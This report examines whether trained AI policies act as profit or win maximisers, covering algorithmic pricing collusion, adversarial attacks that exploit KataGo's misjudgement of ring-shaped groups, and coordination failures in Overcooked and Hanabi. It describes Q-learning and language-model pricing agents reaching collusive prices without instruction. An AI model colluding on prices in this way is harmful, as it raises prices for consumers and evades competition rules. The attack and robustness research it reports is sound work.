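Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two of these programs compete in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single period, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47 and earns each firm 0.223, while the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is 1.93 and earns each firm 0.338. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

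Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. Each combination of learning and exploration settings had 1,000 sessions, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across combinations. It was 85% in the case the paper studied most closely, which corresponds to a price of about 1.77 if both firms charge the same. That price, and the profits at particular prices below, were calculated for this text from the paper's demand formula. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they had no way to communicate.

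High prices alone don't prove collusion, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let both go back to their learned policies. In many sessions both programs had settled on 1.78. Cutting to about 1.6 raises a firm's profit from 0.323 to 0.355 in that period. In the next period, the other program dropped to about 1.54 on average, and the first program also charged a low price. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so the first program loses more than twice what it gained. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable overall.

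### Patient maximisers or incomplete learning

One reading of these results is that the trained programs play like patient profit maximisers in a collusive equilibrium. On that reading, the fixed-utility model works well, with discounted profit as the utility function. In about half of the sessions, each policy was an exact best response to the other at the prices they reached, and on average a program could have raised its discounted profit by only 0.2% by switching to a best response. The programs also competed more when they had less reason to collude. With δ = 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival, also made only modest gains.

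The rival explanation is that prices stay high because the programs never learn that undercutting would earn more. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not affect their pricing. Two firms sold identical products that cost 2 to make, and customers would pay up to 10. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged still settled on prices well above cost.

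Suppose both firms charge 6 and share the market, earning 2 each if the total quantity sold is 1. Charging 5.9 would earn one firm 3.9. But the last time its program tried 5.9, the rival may have been charging 5, so the firm sold nothing and the program lowered its estimate of what 5.9 earns. Since 5.9 now looks worse than 6, the program doesn't try it again, and the estimate is never corrected. Asker and colleagues also tested programs that calculate after every period what each other price would have earned. These programs learned to undercut and quickly reached competitive prices. Even building in the fact that demand falls as price rises lowered prices much more effectively than random experimentation did.

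Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that seemingly collusive behaviour among programs that operate batteries could come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, criticised the 2020 study directly. They simplified it to two possible prices and found that many of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of a price cut, a low-price response and a recovery. The speed of learning was another objection, since programs needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. With δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after its first 100 periods makes up only 0.6% of the objective it starts with, if its profit is steady. A firm with that objective would have no reason to spend hundreds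 of thousands of periods learning to collude.

This objection applies to the learning process, but not necessarily to the resulting policy. Like natural selection, a slow and wasteful learning process can still produce a policy that is close to a best response to its partner's policy.

### Tests that separate the two readings

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, proposed tests to distinguish what they call genuine collusion from spurious collusion. They made the programs impatient or removed their memory, so that collusion was impossible or not an equilibrium. If prices stay high anyway, the programs are failing to optimise.

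The result depended on how the programs explored. Asker and colleagues had mostly used optimistic initialisation, in which every entry starts too high and the program tries each price until experience lowers its entry. With this method, prices stayed high even when the programs had no memory or patience, and the programs did not punish forced price cuts. With random exploration, memoryless programs almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above a cost of 1. Patient programs with memory earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished forced cuts.

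Both readings are right about some programs. Asker and colleagues found that adding random exploration had limited success, but they added it to optimistic initialisation and ran it for a limited time. They also found that programs that calculated perfectly still kept prices above the competitive level when they gave weight to future profits, though by less than programs that learned only from their own choices. Much of the remaining gap was unrelated to punishment. The number of possible prices also matters. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) had firms take turns setting prices. It found collusive equilibria when few prices were available, but increasingly found uneven price cycles when there were more.

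For a trained pair, the most informative test is whether each policy is a best response to the other, because that can be calculated from the two tables. A return to high prices after a forced cut is weaker evidence, for the reason den Boer and colleagues give. Market data are weaker still. Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon's marketplace have found signs that pricing algorithms raise prices, but according to the 2023 paper, such studies typically can't identify the mechanism.

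### Trained policies meet new rivals

A policy that passes these tests with its training partner may not collude with other rivals. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained pairs of Q-learning programs in almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues used, with 20 possible prices and eight cost levels from 1 to 1.7. Training produced an average profit gain of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the cost level. They then took one policy from each of two separately trained pairs, froze both, and let them compete from a random starting point. Each policy faced a new rival in the same market it had trained in.

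Collusion disappeared. The average profit fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the frozen policies played.

The researchers also changed the rival's production cost. They raised or lowered the quality of its product by the same amount, so that competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same and only prices needed to shift. The profit gain fell by 72% on average. Surprisingly, it fell most when the rival's cost was the same or nearly the same as in training. Profits were higher when the costs differed more, but most of the extra profit went to the firm with the lower cost.

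The cause was overfitting, meaning that a policy had adapted to details of its training that don't hold elsewhere. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still react very differently to a price cut, but those reactions never showed during normal operation. Eschenbaum and colleagues took one policy from each of two such pairs and traced where the two would go from every possible state. The mixed pair could reach several different outcomes, none of which was the high price that both policies had charged in training.

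A simplified example shows how two collusive policies can fail together. Suppose that firms can charge a high or a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Consider two policies:

- The forgiving policy charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise.
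- The unforgiving policy charges the high price only if both firms did so last period.

Two forgiving firms can charge the high price forever, as can two unforgiving ones, and with δ = 0.95 each policy is a best response to a copy of itself. When a forgiving firm meets an unforgiving one after a period in which both charged the low price, the forgiving firm returns to the high price and earns 0 while its rival earns 4. In the next period both charge the low price and earn 1, and the cycle repeats. The forgiving firm averages 0.5 per period, although it could earn 1 by always charging the low price.

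An analyst who watched the forgiving firm with its training partner could reasonably model it as a patient profit maximiser. That model predicts that the firm will stop raising its price once the rival changes, but the firm raises it every second period. The policy was a best response to its training partner and has no means of computing a best response to a different rival. Real profit maximisers could also miscoordinate at first, because repeated games have many equilibria and a utility function doesn't determine which one a rival expects, but they would notice the losses and adjust.

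### Relearning and simpler policies

Programs that keep learning can also adjust, but slowly. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new opponents, turning exploration off but leaving updating on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues likewise saw collusion return when policies could keep updating, but considered the process too slow for real markets. Whether it is too slow depends on how often prices change. If relearning takes 40,000 periods, it lasts about four weeks when firms change prices every minute and more than four years when they change them hourly.

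Eschenbaum and colleagues found that letting each program see only its own last price could keep prices high against new rivals. In the markets with higher costs, these programs still learned high prices, and frozen policies earned almost the same with new rivals as with their training partners. The researchers conclude that regulators should watch for firms coordinating how they design their algorithms.

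These simpler policies, however, look even less like maximisers. A frozen policy that doesn't take a rival's price as input can't punish a price cut, so a competitor that best-responds could undercut it indefinitely. Its high prices are safe only against programs that don't search for such opportunities.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) lets programs adapt over only a limited number of interactions. It pretrains policies with Q-learning, no-regret methods and language models, then examines which ones owners would choose to deploy against rivals whose policies, costs or quality may differ from those in training. Some Q-learning policies colluded robustly even with a rival that best-responded to them. Policies trained with UCB, a method that favours actions whose payoff is still uncertain, colluded with their training partners, but best-responders could often exploit them. So the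 breakdown that Eschenbaum and colleagues found doesn't affect every learned policy, and an owner could select policies whose collusion carries over to new rivals.

Other recent work disputes how realistic the original experiments were. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that earlier studies relied on stable policies and an unrealistic degree of symmetry between firms, but also reports that more powerful learning methods need less training. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that competitors would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more. It argues that such synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

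### Language models as pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest revision August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without anyone directing them to, and the researchers found similar results in auctions. The objection that Q-learning is too slow to matter therefore doesn't apply to language models, which don't need a million periods of practice in a particular market.

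Fish and colleagues also developed methods for analysing why the models behaved this way, and found that concern about price wars was one factor. A patient profit maximiser would have the same concern, since it cuts its price only if the extra sales outweigh the retaliation.

Seemingly innocuous phrases in the model's instructions substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. This is a problem for an analyst who treats "maximise profit" as the model's fixed utility function. Two firms with the same goal, market and model could charge different prices because their employees worded the instructions differently. The analyst could say that the wording changed the model's patience or its beliefs about rivals, but would then have to re-estimate both for every new set of instructions.

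### Predicting prices after a new firm enters

Suppose a regulator wants to know what will happen to prices when a third firm enters a market with two pricing algorithms. Calvano and colleagues found an average profit gain of 64% when three algorithms trained together, compared with 85% for two. The table shows the prices under each possibility, all calculated for this report using their market and assuming that the entrant has the same costs and quality as the incumbents.

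| After entry | Incumbents' price | Entrant's price |
|---|---|---|
| **All three learn to collude as in the simulations** | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| **Collusion breaks down completely** | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| **Incumbents keep their old two-firm policies** | 1.77 | 1.53 |

If the incumbents are patient profit maximisers, the regulator should expect them to adapt to the entrant, perhaps by threatening a price war, and prices may fall only slightly. The fixed-utility model still doesn't predict a precise price, because with δ = 0.95 three patient firms could sustain any common price from the competitive 1.37 to the monopoly 2.00. The figure of 1.66 comes from simulating the learning process, not from the utility function.

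If the high prices come from incomplete learning, or from policies that fit only their training partner, what happens after a third firm enters depends on how the incumbents run their programs. A table built for two firms does not include a third firm's price. Until the incumbents retrain their programs, those programs react only to each other's prices, so the entrant can charge 1.53 and win 52% of all potential customers without triggering a response. If the owners retrain all the programs together, high prices may return later. The first few months after entry could therefore mislead a regulator in either direction.

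Calvano and colleagues also simulated a firm that kept entering and leaving the market at random. This reduced collusion more than any other change they tried. The profit gain fell below 60%, and fewer than 10% of sessions ended with both policies best-responding to each other. The programs had experienced entry during training, so the result doesn't show how a pair of programs would react to its first entrant.

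Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand access to pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market. A regulator would learn more about entry from such a test if it included unfamiliar rivals and let the programs keep learning only as much as they do in the real market. A test of language models would also have to use each firm's exact instructions. Abada and Lambin propose intervening earlier, while the programs are still learning. Den Boer and colleagues think regulators don't yet need to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel agreement or design it to collude.

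## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fix the payoff, as in two-player poker, but a Go program's policy may not maximise the chance of winning in every position that an opponent can bring about. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for researchers to calculate a program's exploitability directly, as they could for the poker program. They can instead train an opponent to beat the Go program. Whatever that opponent gains is a lower bound on the Go program's exploitability.

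### How KataGo plays and learns

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position (or "visit") at a time. At each step down the tree, it follows the move c with the highest value of

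V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions explored after c, π(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of positions explored after c, N is the number explored from the current position onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same rule from the opponent's side. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

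KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its network so that its move probabilities match the results of the search and its predictions of the winner match who won. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when the search uses more than about 128 visits per move.

KataGo can do well against copies of itself and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock draws every game against a copy but loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium, but a real training run reaches only a tiny fraction of positions, mostly ones that both copies tend to enter. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the other's mistake, so training does little to correct it.

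### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Adam Gleave and colleagues studied them in 2019, in zero-sum games between simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. The attacker could only move its own body, not tamper with what its opponent observed. It could often win just by causing small changes in the other robot's movements. But these robots performed below human level, so they might have lost because they weren't very good.

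Wang and colleagues tested whether a far stronger program would hold up better. They froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program would use its own. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

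The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead on points. The attack stopped working when KataGo used a modest amount of search. The researchers also blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the passing rule.

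| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. The researchers estimate that training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

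### Groups that form a ring

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's liberties). The second adversary places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

In a typical game, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before the adversary's move 189. A Go expert on the team judged that even a player with a few months' experience might have found the right move. KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

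KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the information would keep circulating, and the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack, he estimated that this simple method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so it isn't surprising that training never produced a more accurate one. He also blamed the type of network KataGo uses, and was more than 70% confident in this general explanation.

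If he is right, KataGo uses a rule of thumb to evaluate whether groups are safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The score changed by at most one point and the best next moves stayed the same, but many versions of the network evaluated the two positions very differently. A player who cared only about winning would have no reason to treat them so differently.

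Search helps if it looks far enough ahead to see the capture. Otherwise, it relies on the network's mistaken estimates. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. The adversary had also adapted to deeper search. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 when KataGo used much less search.

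### A novice that beats a superhuman program

The adversary plays Go badly. It ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a beginner on the research team also beat it. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict human moves. Even so, the results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

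People can use the same attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine used the attack by hand to beat Leela Zero, and others have since used it against several more programs.

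### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each network won, with a dash where no result was reported.

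| Network under attack | KataGo-style search with 4,096 visits | With 65,536 visits | Attack's computation as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo 2022, no defence** | 97% | – | 10% |
| **Ring positions, May 2023** | 47% | – | 13% |
| **Ring positions, December 2023** | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| **Ring positions, May 2024** | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 59% | 42% | 26% |
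| **Vision transformer** | – | 78% | 467% |

(The first share is 10% here, instead of 14%, because Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher cost for KataGo's training. The last is large because the new program trained only briefly.)

The later adversaries had more training, and a conference deadline had cut short the training of the May 2023 one, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that the defence made KataGo worse. But the table does show that a network can defeat every attack it has faced and still lose to a new one. Most of the new attacks also used rings, but the rings had different shapes or different stones inside them. These differences look minor to humans and barely affect how hard the attack is for a human to stop.

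One new attack, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search. The network produced by the nine-round defence was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022.

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against one part of Wu's explanation, in which he attributes the weakness to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program's only opponent then has the same strengths and blind spots as the program itself. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two such methods in a two-player fighting game. Both made policies harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat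 every policy more than half the time.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so the win rates they report may not apply to later versions. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) says that Ke Jie, a former world champion, claimed in an August 2026 livestream that people can still beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool. His remark is weak evidence. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that programs of nearly equal strength differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, but the comparison used only one training run per program.

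### What a model of KataGo as a maximiser predicts

An analyst in 2022 could have modelled KataGo as a near-perfect maximiser of its chance of winning. This model works well for games against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo with 512 visits at about 4,500 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The standard formula, 1/(1 + 10^(655/400)), gives that human about a 2% chance of winning an even game.

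A July 2026 match is consistent with such a gap. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, worth about 18 points, because he thought humans could not beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes careful territorial play in the deciding game and does not mention a ring.

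The same model predicts that a 17-kyu player has practically no chance against KataGo, and that KataGo is nearly certain to win with nine extra stones. The adversary and Pelrine proved both predictions wrong. The analyst would also expect a player who wants to win to change its play after losing several games in the same way. But a released KataGo network stays fixed, so the same attack keeps working until someone installs a new version.

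The analyst could try to keep the model by attributing false beliefs to KataGo. Its search already assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as KataGo does. This might explain why, as Shin observed after the match, it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. To explain the lost rings, the analyst would have to add a belief that rings are safe. That belief fits the games KataGo lost, but the analyst would have had little reason to include it before seeing such a loss. Each new attack on a defended network would require another adjustment.

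### Whether rare mistakes matter

KataGo's mistakes about rings hardly matter against ordinary opponents, because rings are very uncommon in normal play. If rings decided one game in a thousand, misjudging them would lower KataGo's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

But an opponent can choose to produce a ring. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each the adversary had still built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. It lost because KataGo broke out or because the adversary missed its chance to capture. How often rings occur therefore depends on which opponents KataGo faces. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary players and 3% against players who use the attack. If 10% of its opponents use the attack, it wins about 90% of its games, and if half of them do, it wins about 51%. Each success gives other players a reason to copy the attack, so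 this change in opponents is an endogenous shift.

Rings are rare in self-play, which also helps explain why the mistake survived training. The bird with the ambiguous berries makes similar errors on rare cases, but it meets those berries by chance, whereas KataGo's opponents gain from finding the cases that its training covered poorly.

The rarity of a weakness offers some protection until somebody finds it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with rings before their adversary did. Finding the attack took a lot of computation, but afterwards a person could learn it from game records and use it against programs whose networks they had never examined. A professional who uses KataGo to study ordinary games can mostly ignore the problem because nobody is steering those games towards its mistakes, but it matters in a tournament,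 where every opponent benefits when KataGo blunders.

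## Kitchen partners in Overcooked who share a goal and fail to coordinate

KataGo lost to opponents who gained from its mistakes, but trained policies can also fail with partners who share their goal. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so no player gains from another's mistakes. An analyst who knows the reward may still be unable to predict what a policy will do, because such a game can have many equilibria and the utility function doesn't determine which one the policy has learned.

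### Two pairs and ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers without communicating. Both get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Suppose two pairs of programs train separately. The first pair happens to match on lever 3, earns a reward and keeps pulling it, and the second pair settles on lever 8 in the same way. Each player now scores 1 in every round, but if the pairs swap partners, all four players score 0.

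"Pull lever 3" is a convention, a rule that works only because the partner follows it. Any of the ten levers would work equally well, and it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to pull the same one. Both players can also choose at random from the same set of levers, which brings the total number of equilibria to 1,023. All four programs have the same utility function and best-respond to their training partners. The fixed-utility model fits them perfectly, but only their training history explains why one pair pulls lever 3 and the other lever 8. Game theorists call the problem of explaining which equilibrium players reach equilibrium selection.

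Like the pricing policies matched with new rivals, a frozen policy that only learned "pull lever 3" would keep scoring 0 with a new partner, whereas a true maximiser might choose the wrong lever at first but would then adjust.

### Cooking with a copy, a model and a person

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens. In one, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, neither can finish a soup alone.

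Some agents trained by self-play or together in a small group. Others trained with a model of a human. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, split the recordings in half, and trained one network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator served as the training partner and the other as a stand-in for a person during testing.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. With the stand-in, they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people, while agents trained with the human model did much better. The stand-in's mistakes don't fully explain the drop, because an agent trained with that same stand-in scored far higher.

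Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play online, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model beat both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Their overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers had excluded 41 games, mostly because people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect was also weaker than with the stand-in, possibly because people adapted. Some learned to keep out of a corner that the self-play agent always walked through with its soup.

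The self-play agents rarely adapted in return. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they moved as if traffic flowed in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues' explanation is that the agents act as if their partner will behave like them. An analyst could therefore describe such an agent as maximising points under a false belief about its partner, but that belief would have to persist despite repeated collisions.

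Programs that explicitly maximise the score can fail too. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It scored far less with the stand-in than with a copy of itself, apparently because it planned for a partner that moves as efficiently as possible. A planner with an exact model of the stand-in did well, but one that used the other imitator as its model often got stuck in a loop. So even for a real maximiser, the analyst has to know how it models its partner.

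Mistaken beliefs of this kind do less harm in two-player zero-sum games. In an example from the paper, a player who prepares for the opponent's best reply expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the player aims for 8 points but gets 1 when the partner errs. The post *human ai collaboration* adds that cooperative games lack the guaranteed minimum reward that self-play tends towards in competitive games.

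### Removing arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

One remedy is to train agents so that they can't rely on arbitrary conventions. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every training episode.

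Suppose one of the ten levers pays 0.9 and the other nine pay 1. Self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever. The other nine are interchangeable, since a relabelling can turn any of them into any other, so a pair that relies on one of them will match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff is unique. Two other-play agents will therefore both pull it and earn 0.9, even if they have never played together.

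Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited supply of hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Hints can also carry hidden meanings. One self-play agent used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a new partner took the same hint to mean that it should play the second card.

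Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 possible relabellings. Other-play makes it useless to assign a special meaning to blue, because the partner may see blue as red. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and compared how they scored when paired with their training partners and when paired with other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
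|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play and other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play and card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **All three** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play only with their training partners. Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are safe to play or discard. On its own, it helped slightly more than other-play did, perhaps because it rewards agents for using the literal meaning of hints.

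Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with copies that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so an agent's score with such copies is a poor predictor of its score with people.

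Other-play removes only conventions that break a known symmetry. One agent still learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are swapped. The programmer also has to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Cui, Hu and colleagues got competitive results without symmetries by training a hierarchy of agents simultaneously, with each level learning to respond to the one below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead presents a method for learning a broader class of symmetries than relabellings.

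Other-play also assumes that the partner's designer uses it. An other-play agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0 with a self-play agent that pulls a different lever. Hu and colleagues prove that designers who can't agree on labels in advance do best if they all choose other-play, but people often share labels. If the levers were numbered, two strangers might both pick number 1, and a method that ignores labels couldn't coordinate this way.

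### Testing agents with unfamiliar groups

Hanabi and the cooking task are each a single game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of 21 games with more than 80 test scenarios. Agents can train in a game for as long as their designers like. The researchers then test them in the same game with a "background population" of trained agents they have never encountered. In some scenarios the agents being tested are a minority that must fit in with an existing group, and in others they are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar agents.

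Agents often did well in training but badly in the test scenarios. Surprisingly, agents trained to maximise the group's reward were generally less robust than agents trained to maximise their own. In Stag Hunt, for example, the two kinds of agent had similar training scores, but some of the group-reward agents did little better than chance with new partners. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to training in which everyone cooperated, so the agents never learned to deal with defectors.

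Concern for others doesn't explain that failure. In the usual version of Stag Hunt, a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts a hare gets a small, certain payoff without reducing the other player's payoff. Even a player who wanted to maximise the group's total would therefore switch to hares if its partner wouldn't hunt stags. The agents were trained with the group's total as their reward, but their policies didn't maximise it with new partners.

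The ranking was different in a game where players must clean a shared river so that berries can grow. Only agents trained on the group's reward learned to do significantly better than random in that game. The suite also included two cooking games based on Overcooked, but no agent learned to play them better than chance even in training, so their results are not evidence of how well cooks adapt to strangers.

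### Training with more kinds of partner

An agent that has met many conventions in training may learn to recognise which one its partner follows. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds and the partner always pulls the same lever, which could be any of the ten. An agent that always pulls lever 3 averages 1 point in total. An agent that copies its partner's last choice averages 0.1 points in the first round and earns 1 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.1. Varied training can't help in a single round, because the agent has nothing to copy.

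In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to Overcooked. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. They then froze these 96 policies and trained a new agent to cook with all of them. The separately trained agents had different conventions, and the saved versions had different levels of skill.

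Both sources of variety mattered. With an imitator of human play as its partner, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained solely with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the scores were 8.6 and 1.0. In games with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a human model, and people preferred it. It used the two pots almost equally, as people do.

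Training only with a pool of frozen partners can leave an agent unprepared for partners who adapt, as the lever game also illustrates. If two agents that copy their partner's last choice start on levers 3 and 8, they will swap levers every round and never match. If each copied only half the time, they would match in two rounds on average. But an agent whose training partners never switch has no reason to learn this hesitation, since copying immediately earns more reward. People do adapt, so an agent that always gives way may step aside at the same moment as the person.

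Human data should help with this, but a model of human play can also be too narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models trained to imitate the players in the original Overcooked recordings didn't cover the full range of human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses data from either simulated agents or humans to train a model that generates many different partners.

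Carroll and colleagues suggested that agents might learn more general ways of coordinating if they trained in many different kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simple foraging game, in which two players earn a reward by going to the same one of two locations. Self-play agents trained with many different pairs of locations still formed conventions. They coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners.

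Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with a pool of such partners across many environments, and had it predict the next state of the game. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so this task encourages the network to represent its partner's behaviour. When both the partner and the locations were new, this agent scored about twice as high as the self-play agents. It was also tested in Overcooked with 73 human participants, in two kitchens it had not trained in. There it scored higher than five other methods, four of which had trained in those kitchens.

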